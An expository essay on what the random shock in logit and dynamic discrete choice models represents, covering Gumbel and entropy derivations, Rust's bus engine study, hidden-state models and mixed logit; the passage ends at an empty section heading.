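# What the random shock in logit choice models means: hidden information, taste or error

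## The logit formula and the question of what its noise stands for

A logit choice model is a formula that converts the values of several options into the probability that a person picks each one. Better options get higher probabilities, but even poor options have some chance of being picked. Economists fit the formula to records of people's choices, such as which job a worker accepted or which treatment a physician ordered, to estimate what those people wanted. Machine learning researchers fit it to the behaviour of skilled drivers and pilots to infer a goal they can give to a machine.

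People in the same situation do not always make the same choice, so the logit model adds a random number, called the shock, to the value of each option. Researchers disagree about what the shock represents. It may be something the person knew and the researcher did not, a passing change of taste, or a mistake. The arithmetic can be identical in all three cases, but the conclusion about the person's values differs a good deal.

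McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the idea of random values to the psychologist Thurstone, who in 1927 described people as drawing a scale of values at random and choosing the option that scored highest on it. Luce derived the logit formula in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities, and a year later Block and Marschak showed that a model of Thurstone's kind could also produce it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, continue this history in the two fields named in the title. Dynamic discrete choice, which grew out of Rust's 1987 work, is the econometric method of estimating rewards from sequences of choices among finitely many actions. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, is the machine learning method of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour.

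### One driver and two routes

Suppose a person can drive to work by route A or route B. To an observer, every morning looks the same, with the same hour, weather and traffic. Over many mornings, the person takes A 73% of the time and B 27%.

The driver is the agent. The analyst is whoever tries to infer the agent's rewards from the choices, whether an economist or a learning algorithm. The state, s, is everything the analyst can observe about the situation, and the action, a, is the route the agent takes. The systematic reward, r(s,a), is the part of an action's payoff that the analyst models and estimates. Actions can also change the next state (a driver who runs the tank down on Monday has to refuel on Tuesday), so a model of repeated decisions needs a discount factor, β, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward that arrives one period later. A policy, π(a|s), gives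 the probability of each action in each state. The analyst can read the policy directly from the data, and here π(A|s) is 0.73.

Both fields begin by assuming that the agent maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. Unless actions tie for the highest value, such an agent always takes the same action in a given state. If A is the better route, the driver takes B with probability zero. The probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of the choices in it, so a single trip along B makes the driver's record impossible. An exact tie would allow some trips along B, but it is compatible with any split and gives no reason to expect 73% rather than 50%.

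Rawat and Rust call this a problem of statistical degeneracy. Econometricians solve it by assuming that the agent sees part of the state that the analyst does not. The agent still follows a fixed rule, and the choices look random only to the analyst.

### The formula from Gumbel shocks

Let Q(s,a) be the action value, which is the immediate reward of action a plus the discounted value of what follows. Each action also gets its own shock, ε(a), and the agent takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). In the driver's case, tomorrow is the same whichever route the driver takes today, so the action values of the two routes differ only in their immediate rewards.

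Modellers nearly always draw the shocks from the Gumbel distribution, which also goes by the name of type 1 extreme value. In its standard form, the probability that a draw falls below x is

F(x) = exp(−exp(−x)).

This distribution has a single peak at zero and a long right tail, so very large positive draws are more common than very large negative ones. Its mean is about 0.577 and its standard deviation about 1.28. The modeller makes shocks larger or smaller by multiplying each draw by a scale, σ, which machine learning researchers call the temperature. Modellers also usually subtract the mean from every shock so that the shocks average zero. This shifts all options by the same amount, so it doesn't change any choice.

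The logit formula then follows in a few lines. Set σ to 1 and use the uncentred shocks. Write w(A) for exp(Q(s,A)), w(B) for exp(Q(s,B)) and W for their sum. Suppose the total for route A comes out at x, and let y stand for exp(−x). Route A wins if the total for B is below x, and the distribution function above puts the probability of that at exp(−w(B)·y). The density of A's total at x is w(A)·y·exp(−w(A)·y). The product of the two is w(A)·y·exp(−W·y), and integrating it over every possible x gives w(A)/W. Nothing in the argument depends on there being only two routes. With any number of actions, and with σ restored,

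π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ),

where the sum runs over every available action b. Economists know this as the multinomial logit formula and computer scientists as softmax.

The derivation is shorter for two options. The difference between two independent Gumbel shocks of the same scale follows the logistic distribution, a property given in Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model*. The probability of A is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−gap/σ)), where the gap is the value of A minus the value of B. The driver's odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.70, and the natural logarithm of 2.70 is 0.99. With σ equal to 1, the analyst concludes that route A is worth about 1 unit more than route B. (A gap of exactly 1 gives 73.1%.) For convenience, the reward of A can be set at 1 and that of B at 0.

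McFadden reports that independent and identically distributed shocks yield Luce's formula if and only if they follow the distribution function above, which he calls "Weibull". The "only if" part requires choices among more than two options. Carson, Sun and Sun (2024), in *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components*, point out that with two options, the mirror image of the Gumbel distribution, which has its long tail on the left, gives exactly the same probabilities. The driver's 73/27 split is therefore consistent with either distribution. With more options, the probabilities soon diverge. In an example with five pairs of running shoes, whose systematic values run from 0.25 to 2, Gumbel shocks give the best pair 43.7% of the market and the worst 7.6%, while the mirror-image shocks give 52.7% and 3.2%. Carson and colleagues also fitted both versions to six datasets from textbooks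 and well-known papers, and the mirror image fitted better in all six. They do not claim it is better in general, but the result suggests that the Gumbel is popular more for its simple algebra than for evidence about how people choose.

The logit formula also assumes that the shocks are independent across options. Suppose the road authority adds a third route, a lane parallel to B with its own sign. The formula gives the new lane its own independent shock, so A's share falls from 73% to about 58% and the two versions of B take 21% each. Intuitively, A should keep its 73%. McFadden, who credits the objection to Debreu, makes the same point with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. Whether the prediction is absurd depends on what the shock is. If it is a mistake made separately for each signpost, a second signpost gives the agent another opportunity to make one. If it is a fact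 about the road, both lanes share it and their shocks are not independent.

### The formula from entropy

The same probabilities come out of a model with no shocks in it at all. Here the agent picks a policy rather than an action, and the model gives credit for spreading the choices out. The measure of spread is entropy,

H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when every action is equally likely. With two routes, entropy is 0 for a driver who always takes A, 0.693 for one who chooses by tossing a fair coin, and 0.582 for one whose choice probabilities are split 73/27.

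Suppose the agent maximises expected reward plus σ times entropy. With σ at 1 and rewards of 1 and 0, always taking A scores 1. The coin toss scores 0.5 in expected reward plus 0.693 in entropy, or 1.193. The 73/27 split scores 0.731 + 0.582, or 1.313, and no other split does better. Let p be the probability of A. As p rises, expected reward increases at a rate equal to the gap between the rewards, and the entropy term changes at a rate of −σ log(p/(1−p)). The two effects cancel when the log odds equal the gap divided by σ, which is the logit formula again. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the general case for any finite number of actions.

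This pairing of a shock distribution with a measure of spread extends beyond logit. Discrete choice theorists describe a random utility model by its surplus function, the expected value of the best option, including the shocks. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) derives a "generalized entropy function" from the surplus function. Maximising expected value plus this generalized entropy gives the choice probabilities of the original model. For Gumbel shocks, the generalized entropy is the ordinary entropy above.

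### The average shock on a chosen action

What connects the two derivations is the size of the shock on the action that the agent actually takes. Centred shocks average zero over all options and all mornings, but the agent selects. An action with a lucky shock is more likely to win, so the shock on the winner averages more than zero. For Gumbel shocks with mean zero,

E[ε(a) | a chosen] = −σ log π(a|s).

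The proof uses the product from the first derivation. Given that A wins, the density of the winning total at x is proportional to y·exp(−W·y). That expression contains W, the sum over all the options, and nothing else about A. The winning total therefore has the same distribution whichever option wins. It follows that its average is the same too, and for centred shocks that average is

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ),

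the soft value of the state. So Q(s,a) plus the average shock on a, when the agent chooses a, equals V(s) for every action. The average shock must be V(s) − Q(s,a), and taking the logarithm of the logit formula shows that this difference is −σ log π(a|s).

In the driver's case the soft value is log(e + 1), or 1.313. The shock on the chosen route averages 0.313 on mornings when the agent takes A and 1.313 on mornings when the agent takes B, so systematic reward plus shock averages 1.313 either way. Under this model, when a person takes the route with the lower systematic reward, the shock on that route is on average large enough to make up the difference. Whether the agent gains anything from the shock, and so whether overriding the choice would help the agent, depends on what the shock is.

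Over both kinds of morning, the average shock on the chosen route is 0.731 × 0.313 + 0.269 × 1.313 = 0.582, which is the entropy of the 73/27 split. Entropy plays the same role in the second model as the average shock on the chosen route plays in the first, which is why the two models give the same probabilities and the same total.

### The same behaviour in sequential problems

The agreement carries over to decisions with lasting effects. In both models the action values satisfy

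Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and V is the soft value. Starting from any guess at the action values and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, the analyst gets ever closer to a single solution, because each round shrinks the largest remaining error by at least the factor β. Equal rewards, discount factor and rules for how states change therefore lead to equal action values and an equal policy.

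Kang states this as a theorem. When one model has Gumbel shocks with mean zero and scale 1, and the other has an entropy term with weight 1, the two models give the same probability to every sequence of states and actions. A different mean shifts all the action values by the same constant and leaves the policy unchanged. The scale also matters little, because Rawat and Rust carry a general σ through both derivations, and dividing every reward and shock by σ turns their case into Kang's. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, call the equivalence a folk theorem and credit Ermon and co-authors (2015) with first observing it.

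An analyst who has only a log of states and actions cannot tell the theorem's two models apart, however long the log is. In both models, the agent anticipates future shocks, or future entropy, when valuing the next state. An agent who leaves these out can behave differently, so the theorem does not extend to every account of noisy choice.

The theorem does not make the two stories equally believable either. In the econometric model, as Rawat and Rust explain, the entropy term is the expected value of rewards that the agent sees and the analyst does not. In the machine learning version, it represents a direct preference for mixing one's choices. They doubt that people have such a preference, since in economics a person cares about a policy only for the rewards it brings. That doubt is reasonable when the model describes a person, such as a commuter, but it has less force when a researcher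 adds entropy for another purpose, such as making a learning algorithm keep trying every action.

### Only the ratio of reward to noise

Rearranging the logit formula for two actions gives

log(π(A|s)/π(B|s)) = (Q(s,A) − Q(s,B)) / σ.

The analyst can measure the left side of the formula. On the right side, a gap of 1 with σ at 1 gives the same number as a gap of 10 with σ at 10, and in both cases the driver takes A on 73% of mornings. Choices therefore determine the ratio of the gap to σ, but not either quantity separately. For this reason, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, set the temperature to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units, which is standard practice in both fields.

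Bierlaire warns that the scale still exists even though the data cannot identify it. With the gap held at 1, the driver would take A on practically every morning if σ were 0.1, but on only 52% of mornings if σ were 10. As the noise shrinks to zero, the choice becomes deterministic, and as it grows without bound, every option becomes equally likely.

This problem affects comparisons between people most. A second driver who takes A on 88% of mornings has log odds of 2. This driver may care twice as much as the first about the difference between the routes, or may care equally and have shocks half the size. Researchers who read the shock as error call 1/σ the rationality coefficient, and if the shocks are smaller, they would say the second driver chooses more reliably. They cannot tell from the percentage alone which description is right.

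An analyst can estimate some quantities without knowing how noisy the agent is, because σ cancels. If the reward falls by one amount for each minute on the road and by another for each euro of toll, the analyst can estimate each amount divided by σ from the agent's choices. The ratio of the first estimate to the second is the value of a minute in euros.

Rewards are even harder to infer from choices in sequential problems. The log odds there give differences in action values, and each action value combines the current reward with the value of the future, so many reward functions fit the same policy. With σ set to 1, the logarithm of the policy is always one of them. For the driver, it assigns −0.31 to A and −1.31 to B, which again differ by 1. To single out one reward function, economists commonly assume that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. Rawat and Rust caution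 that if this assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong even though the model fits the observed behaviour perfectly, and predictions for a changed environment may fail.

### Five explanations for the 27%

The driver may know something about the roads on those mornings that the analyst does not, such as a report of an accident on A, and may be choosing the better route every time. Or the driver's taste may change from one morning to the next, which McFadden shows is formally equivalent to sampling many people whose tastes differ but never change. Or A may be the better route every morning, and the driver takes B by mistake. The randomness may instead come from the analyst, who knows only certain averages of the driver's behaviour and, out of caution, adopts the most spread-out probabilities that match them. Or finding out which route is better may take effort and attention, so the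 driver settles for a rough idea and sometimes takes the worse route.

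## The shock as information the agent has and the analyst lacks

On the unobserved-state reading, the shock is a real payoff that the agent sees and the analyst does not. Each of the driver's trips along B has a cause, such as a radio report of an accident on A.

Rust (1985), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes*, formalized this reading. The full state of the decision is the pair (s, ε), and anyone who saw both could predict the action exactly. Choice probabilities arise only because the analyst sees s alone and has to average over the possible values of ε.

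This reading has several advantages. It fits the fact that analysts nearly always know less about a decision than the person who made it. It also assumes that the agent always maximises reward, whether or not the analyst can see where the reward comes from. And it explains why behaviour varies without assuming that anyone enjoys varying it.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

The standard example is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the city bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher decided for each bus whether to keep the engine or replace it with one the company's machine shop had rebuilt. Replacing an engine too early wastes a working one, but waiting too long risks a breakdown on the road, which means towing, repairs and annoyed passengers. Rust argued that Zurcher's 20-plus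 years of experience had given him plenty of time to learn, and that he had good reason to choose well if he valued his job.

Zurcher gave Rust records on 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. For each bus, they contained monthly odometer readings and a diary of workshop visits, including the parts mechanics repaired or replaced. The engines Zurcher replaced had run about 216,000 miles on average, but the mileage ranged from a little over 80,000 to nearly 390,000, so mileage alone evidently did not determine when an engine was replaced.

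A superintendent can listen to an engine, look at its oil and ask the driver how the bus climbs hills. He also knows which mechanics are free and whether a rebuilt engine is ready. In a course notebook on the model, Iskhakov remarks that Zurcher observed many attributes of each bus and that the model keeps only the main one. Rust used the mileage since the last engine replacement. He had no figures for ordinary running costs or unexpected breakdowns. The shock therefore has to represent the engine's sound, the condition of its oil and the state of the workshop.

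The shock also absorbs errors in the records. In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All*, a replication of the study, Ferrall (2023) notes that the recorded month of a replacement sometimes differs by one from the month that the odometer implies. The model treats such an error as part of the payoff, although no actual payoff corresponds to it.

The model has two actions. Keeping an engine with mileage s costs c(s), the expected running cost for the month, including the probability of a breakdown times the cost of one. Replacing the engine costs RC + c(0), where RC is the price of the job and c(0) is the running cost of a fresh engine. In the version discussed here, mileage is divided into 90 bins of 5,000 miles, and the running cost rises by the same amount from each bin to the next.

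Rust estimated the model with two loops. For each guess of RC and the slope of the running cost, an inner loop solves for the action values. These values give a probability for every decision in the record. An outer loop adjusts the guesses until the whole record is as probable as possible.

Choices reveal rewards only in units of σ, but Rust also had prices, which let him convert those units into dollars. Replacing an engine in the 104 buses he used for estimation cost $8,062 on average. The estimated cost is 9.76 units, so one unit is worth about $826 if the price covers the company's full cost of a replacement. The table applies the same arithmetic to the newer and older buses separately, using Rust's original estimates with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999.

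| Buses | Price of a replacement | Estimated cost in units of σ | One unit in dollars | Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 buses, model years 1979–1983 | $9,499 | 11.73 | $810 | $3.91 |
| 37 buses, model year 1975 | $7,513 | 10.08 | $746 | $1.71 |
| All 104 | $8,062 | 9.76 | $826 | $2.17 |

Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses 57,600 miles earlier on average, although each replacement cost about a quarter more. Rust presumed that running costs rose faster in those buses, and his estimates are consistent with this. But he inferred running costs from Zurcher's replacement decisions, so the estimates could hardly have shown anything else. If Zurcher had simply been too anxious about the new buses, his anxiety would have appeared in the model as a higher running cost.

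Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead. An agent who ignores the future counts only one month of savings from a new engine, so with β at 0 the running cost has to rise about 27 times as fast, in units of σ, to explain the same replacements. The test clearly rejects this version for all 104 buses, with a p-value of 0.0004, but the result for the 1975 buses alone is borderline, with a p-value of 0.053. Ferrall found an error in how the original code sorted mileage into bins, corrected it, and obtained nearly the same test results.

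### The three assumptions

In Rust's model, the hidden information is added to the reward, is drawn anew each period, and follows a Gumbel distribution. If the shock is a real payoff, each of these assumptions is a claim about engines and workshops that could be false.

Additivity means that the full reward is r(s,a) + ε(a). A given fault must therefore raise the cost of keeping an engine by the same amount at 50,000 miles as at 250,000. If a worn part does more damage in an old engine than in a new one, the effect of the hidden information depends on the observed mileage, and a simple sum is wrong.

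Economists call the assumption that each month's shock is fresh "conditional independence". In his 1985 paper, Rust separates it into two restrictions. First, once the analyst knows this month's observed state, last month's shock gives no further information about this month's shock. Second, the shock does not affect how the observed state changes, so next month's mileage may depend on this month's mileage and on Zurcher's decision but not on a noise in the gearbox. The distribution of the shocks can still vary with the observed state, so shocks could be larger for old engines than for new ones.

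Drawing a fresh shock each period makes the problem much easier to solve. An agent who knows that today's shock will be gone tomorrow can ignore it when valuing tomorrow. The analyst then needs values only for two actions in each of 90 mileage bins, instead of for every combination of mileage and shock.

The Gumbel distribution is also a convenience. Rust pointed out in 1985 that normal shocks would require numerical integration, and he suggested the Gumbel family to save computer time. Rawat and Rust still describe both the Gumbel distribution and conditional independence as restrictive, and say that researchers assume independence for computational reasons.

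The distribution has odd consequences when the shocks are measured in dollars. Take a mileage at which the model gives replacement a probability of 1%. The action value of keeping the engine is then higher by σ log 99, or about $3,800, and Zurcher replaces only if the hidden information favours replacement by more than that. When he does replace, the shock on replacing averages about $3,800, by the formula for the average shock on a chosen action. Since shocks average zero overall, the shock on keeping averages about −$820 in those same cases. So in the model, most of the decision comes from something unusually good about replacing that month, such as an idle mechanic, and little comes from anything wrong with the engine.

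This split comes entirely from the Gumbel's long right tail. The mirror-image distribution, which Carson and colleagues fitted to other data, reverses the two figures. With only two actions, both distributions give the same choice probabilities, so we cannot tell from Zurcher's record whether he was responding to bad engines or to good opportunities.

### What the systematic reward means

The shocks average zero in every observed state, so the expected payoff of an action, given what the analyst can see, is

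E[r(s,a) + ε(a) | s] = r(s,a).

On this reading, the systematic reward is an average payoff. The systematic reward for keeping an engine at 200,000 miles is the average over all engines with that mileage, including those that run smoothly and those that are about to fail, so it need not equal the payoff of keeping any particular engine. It is also not the average over the engines Zurcher kept, because he used the hidden information to choose them.

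Such an average depends on the analyst's records as well as on the agent. Suppose the analyst studying the two routes obtains the radio station's log of accidents and can now tell clear mornings from mornings with an accident. If accidents explain the driver's choices, the analyst will find that the driver takes A on nearly all clear mornings and B on nearly all the others, and will estimate two rewards for route A instead of one. The driver's preferences have not changed. For the same reason, two analysts with different records can estimate different rewards for the same person and both be right.

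The agent in this model makes no mistakes. Zurcher replaced one engine after some 80,000 miles and left another in its bus for nearly 390,000, and both decisions were right given the information he had at the time and the analyst lacks. A decision can still turn out badly through bad luck, as when a sound engine fails the next day.

Choosing well also requires correct beliefs about what will follow. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe this assumption as strong and possibly dubious. They cite a 2025 study in which Anderson, Rust and their co-authors argue that professional tennis players play suboptimally because their beliefs are distorted. They also observe that people cannot be perfect optimisers if a computer program beats all of them at chess. Rust, who built the model of Zurcher, thus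 does not hold that people in general never err.

### A fault that lasts for months

A part that is cracked in March is still cracked in April. March's shock would therefore help predict April's even when the mileage is known, which conditional independence rules out. Violating this assumption can bias the estimated reward even if the agent chooses perfectly.

Suppose an agent reviews 1,000 engines twice, once at low mileage and once at high mileage. Half the engines have a permanent fault that the agent can see and the analyst cannot. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that the agent considers only the current month and that σ is 1. For a sound engine, the value of replacing minus the value of keeping is −3 at low mileage and −2 at high mileage. A fault adds 2 to either figure. The agent also receives ordinary Gumbel shocks, drawn anew at each review. The true effect of mileage is therefore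 1, and an analyst estimating the running cost should find that number.

The logit formula gives the following results.

| | Sound engines | Faulty engines | All engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service at low mileage | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Replaced at low mileage | 24 (4.7%) | 134 (26.9%) | 158 (15.8%) |
| Still in service at high mileage | 476 | 366 | 842 |
| Replaced at high mileage | 57 (11.9%) | 183 (50.0%) | 240 (28.5%) |

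The analyst sees only the last column, where the log odds of replacement rise from −1.67 to −0.92, and concludes that mileage adds 0.75 to the value of replacing, a quarter less than it really does. The estimate is too low because the agent removed faulty engines at a higher rate than sound ones. This left a smaller share of faulty engines at high mileage than at the start, which offset part of the effect of wear on the replacement rate.

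About half of the error arises because faults persist from one review to the next. If a newly drawn half of the engines were faulty at each review, the analyst would estimate 0.87 instead of 0.75. That estimate would still be too low because a mixture of faults and Gumbel shocks does not follow a Gumbel distribution. The error from persistence grows with the time engines spend at low mileage. If they spend five months there before reaching high mileage, the agent has five chances to remove the faulty ones, and the analyst's estimate falls to 0.47.

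Lasting faults cause another problem when the agent plans ahead. In the 1% case above, hidden information had to favour replacement by $3,800. Ignoring discounting, a fault that costs an extra $100 a month and would last 38 months without replacement accounts for that amount. An analyst who assumes that shocks are independent from month to month has to attribute the entire $3,800 to a single month, and so overstates how much conditions in the workshop vary from month to month.

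These errors matter most when the analyst predicts the effects of a change. If replacement becomes cheaper, the agent will remove more of the faulty engines early, and those that reach high mileage will be even sounder. The average payoff of keeping a high-mileage engine will rise, even though engines wear just as they did before. An analyst who assumed that this average was fixed for a given mileage will get the prediction wrong.

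The assumption that shocks don't affect the observed state is also open to doubt. Rust reports that the company moved its older buses to charter work and low-mileage routes. If it did the same with buses that had engine trouble, observed mileage would grow more slowly on buses with faults hidden from the analyst.

### Models with a lasting hidden state

Economists have worked on this problem for decades. One solution is to let each engine, or each agent, belong to a permanent type that the analyst cannot see, and to estimate the share of each type together with its rewards. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2010), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models*, a survey of the field, count permanent unobserved differences among the important departures from Rust's framework. Permanent types would suit the 1,000 engines above, whose faults never go away. They would not suit a fault that develops halfway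 through the record. (When the types are types of people, the hidden state amounts to a difference in taste.)

Another solution is to let the shock carry over, so that this month's value is some fraction of last month's plus a new part. This makes the computation harder. With fresh shocks, the probability of a ten-year record is a product of 120 monthly probabilities. When shocks carry over, the months no longer separate, and the analyst has to allow for every path the hidden shocks could have followed. Rawat and Rust cite a method by Reich (2018) that integrates over these paths recursively, though they consider such methods burdensome. They also cite Norets (2009), whose Bayesian method simulates the hidden values along with the unknown parameters and also lets the analyst relax the Gumbel assumption.

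Connault (2014), in *Hidden Rust Models*, keeps the logit formula and adds a second hidden variable, which moves between a small number of values with fixed probabilities. The agent sees its current value and takes it into account. A new Gumbel shock accounts for the remaining randomness.

The analyst can estimate such a model by keeping a running probability for each value of the hidden variable. In the engine example, the chance of a fault starts at 50%. If the agent keeps an engine at low mileage, that chance falls to 366 out of 842, or 43%. With the effect of mileage at its true value of 1, the predicted rate of replacement at high mileage is then 43% of 50.0% plus 57% of 11.9%, which equals the observed 28.5%. The example takes the size of the fault and its starting share as known, but an analyst would have to estimate them too, and different combinations might fit the same record. Connault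 proves that if the data determine the parameters at one randomly drawn set of values, they do so at almost all sets.

Connault applied the method to teachers in rural Rajasthan, using data from an experiment by Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012). Many of the schools had only one teacher, and teacher absence was a serious problem. The researchers randomly chose 60 of 120 teachers and replaced their flat wage of 1,000 rupees a month with 500 rupees plus 50 for every day worked beyond ten. These teachers also had to photograph themselves with their pupils at the start and end of each day. The observed state includes how many days are left in the month and how many the teacher has already worked. The hidden variable is the teacher's willingness to work, which could reflect an illness or a need to travel.

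When the hidden variable can take three values, the estimated worth of a day off is 65 rupees in one state, 49 in another and −12 in the third, where the teacher would rather work or perhaps fears dismissal. The 50-rupee bonus falls between the two higher figures. A teacher in the 65-rupee state has a 94% probability of staying there the next day, so the average spell lasts about 17 days. In the −12-rupee state, the probability is 81% and the average spell lasts about five days.

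Persistence of this kind matters more in these data than fixed differences between teachers. A model with two hidden states and five parameters fitted better than a 108-parameter model that gave each of the 54 teachers a separate, permanent taste for leisure and money. Adding more hidden states does not always improve the model, however. With seven, the estimated value of a day of leisure was as high as 434 rupees, nearly nine days' bonus, and Connault suspects that the model had begun to fit noise in the data.

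Connault's large-sample theory assumes that the hidden variable changes independently of what the agent does. That is reasonable for a teacher's health but not for a faulty engine, since replacing the engine removes the fault. The estimation method does not require this assumption, so it could also be used in Zurcher's case.

### Whether the shock is only a name for the residual

One objection is that ε is whatever remains after the analyst has fitted a rule to the mileage, so calling it information explains nothing. The objection has some force, because no single decision by Zurcher could contradict a model whose Gumbel shock can take any value. If he had replaced an engine after 500 miles, the analyst would have inferred a very large shock.

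With long records, however, the analyst can test the assumptions, because they limit the patterns that can appear. If shocks are fresh each day, a teacher's absences last week should not help predict whether the teacher is absent today, once the analyst knows how many days the teacher has worked and how many are left. Duflo and co-authors found that a model of this type could not reproduce the correlations in their data, which is evidence against the claim that the hidden information was fresh.

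Absences may cluster because a day off makes the next day off more attractive. In that case, yesterday's choice matters, but anything earlier is irrelevant once the analyst knows the observed state. If a hidden condition is responsible instead, every earlier day gives some clue to the teacher's condition now. Connault considered the records, with 560 to 668 days for each teacher, too short to test this difference directly, so he compared the fit of the two models. The comparison favoured the hidden condition.

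The estimated model can also predict poorly on data not used to estimate it. Connault used the three-state version to predict attendance under two other pay schemes. For the teachers on a flat wage of 1,000 rupees, it predicted 11.5 days out of 25, but they worked 12.9. After the experiment, the treated teachers moved to 700 rupees plus 70 for each day beyond twelve. The model predicted 21.4 days under this scheme, but they worked 17.4. A model by Duflo and co-authors came much closer, with 12.9 and 17.8 days, but they had chosen it partly because it matched the actual figures.

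Rawat and Rust point to better results elsewhere. In Todd and Wolpin (2006), for example, a model estimated on the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group. Such results are good evidence for the estimated rewards and for forward-looking choice, but weaker evidence about the source of the randomness, because an entropy model with the same rewards and σ would have made the same predictions.

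The reply to the sceptic partly works, because an analyst who specifies how long the hidden state lasts and what it affects has made claims that data can refute. But a lasting hidden state need not be a payoff. A teacher who is ill for a week and one who spends a week underestimating what the absences will cost at the end of the month have the same run of absences on record. Connault also acknowledges a view on which the hidden variable has no literal counterpart and only captures the persistence in the data.

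An outside record of the hidden facts would be more persuasive. The diary that Zurcher gave Rust lists the parts repaired at each workshop visit. If the shock stands for what Zurcher knew about an engine's condition, repairs in the preceding months should help predict whether he replaced the engine at a given mileage. Adding those repairs to the observed state should then reduce the share of the variation in his choices that is attributed to the shock.

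## The shock as taste that differs between people and occasions

On the taste reading, the shock is a difference in preference, either between people or within one person from one occasion to the next. The driver may take route B on some mornings just because they would rather go by the river, without having heard any news of an accident.

Thurstone's original model is close to this reading, with taste varying within one person from one occasion to the next. Economists often have only one choice from each of many people, but McFadden's equivalence between one person whose taste changes and many people with different fixed tastes covers that case too.

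### Variation within a person and variation between people

The equivalence is convenient for predicting traffic, but it obscures the difference between two claims about people. Suppose the road authority counts 1,000 commuters one morning, and 731 take route A. Each commuter may be like the driver in the example and take A on 73% of mornings, or 731 may always take A while 269 always take B. Some may also have no preference and pick a road at random.

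*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out how much can be learned from a count like this. A trip along A scores +1 and a trip along B scores −1. Each person has a lasting average score, m, which is 1 for someone who always takes A and 0 for someone who tosses a coin. Across the population, m has mean μ and variance τ, so τ measures lasting disagreement. One anonymous choice per person is enough to find μ, which is 0.46 here, but τ could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 − μ², which is 0.79. Observing more commuters on the same morning would not narrow that range.

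Observing the same people a second time would distinguish taste that differs between people from taste that differs between occasions. Saravanan and colleagues prove that τ/2 equals the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person's two answers disagree. The table applies this result to three populations that look identical on the first morning.

| Population | Share taking A | Two different people disagree | One person differs between two mornings |
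|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes A with 73% probability | 73% | 39% | 39% |
| 731 always take A, 269 always take B | 73% | 39% | 0% |
| 462 always take A, 538 toss a coin | 73% | 39% | 27% |

The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their lasting taste. If someone remembers the first answer and repeats it for consistency, their tastes will look more stable than they are. The theorem also doesn't show whether variation within a person comes from changing taste or from error, since a passing mood and a slip of the hand have the same effect on the count.

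The distinction matters for anyone who wants to tailor suggestions to individuals. If everyone takes A with 73% probability, a navigation app can do no better than suggest A to all of them. If 269 people always take B, the app can identify them and suggest B.

### What the estimated reward describes

When the shocks represent differences between people, the systematic reward r is a property of the population. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) describes r as a common mean and each person's shock as the deviation from it. This mean may not match any one person's preferences. If half the commuters prefer A to B by 4 units and the other half prefer B to A by 4 units, the mean difference is zero, although no commuter is indifferent.

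So r can change even when nobody's preferences do. A new housing estate full of families who like route B would lower the reward of A for the town. The estimate therefore depends on whom the analyst sampled, rather than on the analyst's records as it did on the unobserved-state reading.

The scale σ here measures how much people disagree. Suppose 88% of commuters in a second town take A. They may care more about the difference between the routes than people in the first town do, or their tastes may just be more alike. The same ambiguity arises when one population answers several questions and each question has its own noise scale, as in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). A 90% majority on one question and a 60% majority on another then don't show that the first question matters more to people.

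### Mixed logit

Economists separate lasting taste from the rest of the shock with a model called mixed logit, or random-coefficient logit. Let x(a) be a list of measurable features of option a, such as its minutes and its toll. Person i has their own list of weights, w_i, and values the option at

w_i · x(a) + ε(a),

where the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up. The weights stay with the person, while the Gumbel shock is new on each occasion. If f(w) describes how the weights are distributed over the population, the share choosing option a is

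P(a) = ∫ [exp(w · x(a)) / Σ exp(w · x(b))] f(w) dw.

This is the ordinary logit formula averaged over people. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) bring the model to machine learning in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They credit it to two 1980 papers, one by Boyd and Mellman and the other by Cardell and Dunbar.

Suppose 74% of commuters value A over B by 4 units and 26% value B over A by 4, with σ at 1. A commuter of either type takes the preferred road on 98.2% of mornings. The share on A is 0.74 × 0.982 + 0.26 × 0.018, which is again 73%. Ordinary logit gives the same share with a gap of 1 and a σ of 1. In the mixed model, lasting differences in taste account for most of the variation in choices, and the remaining shock is small compared with the gap.

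When the road authority adds a lane parallel to B, ordinary logit predicts that A's share will fall from 73% to 58%. In the mixed model, the people who like A mostly stay there and those who like B split between its two lanes, so A keeps about 72%.

A mixed model also lets us infer an individual's tastes from their choices. Before we observe any trips, a commuter has a 26% chance of being someone who prefers B. By Bayes' rule, observing one trip along B raises that chance to 95%, because people who prefer A rarely take B.

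### A small preference of the many and a large one of the few

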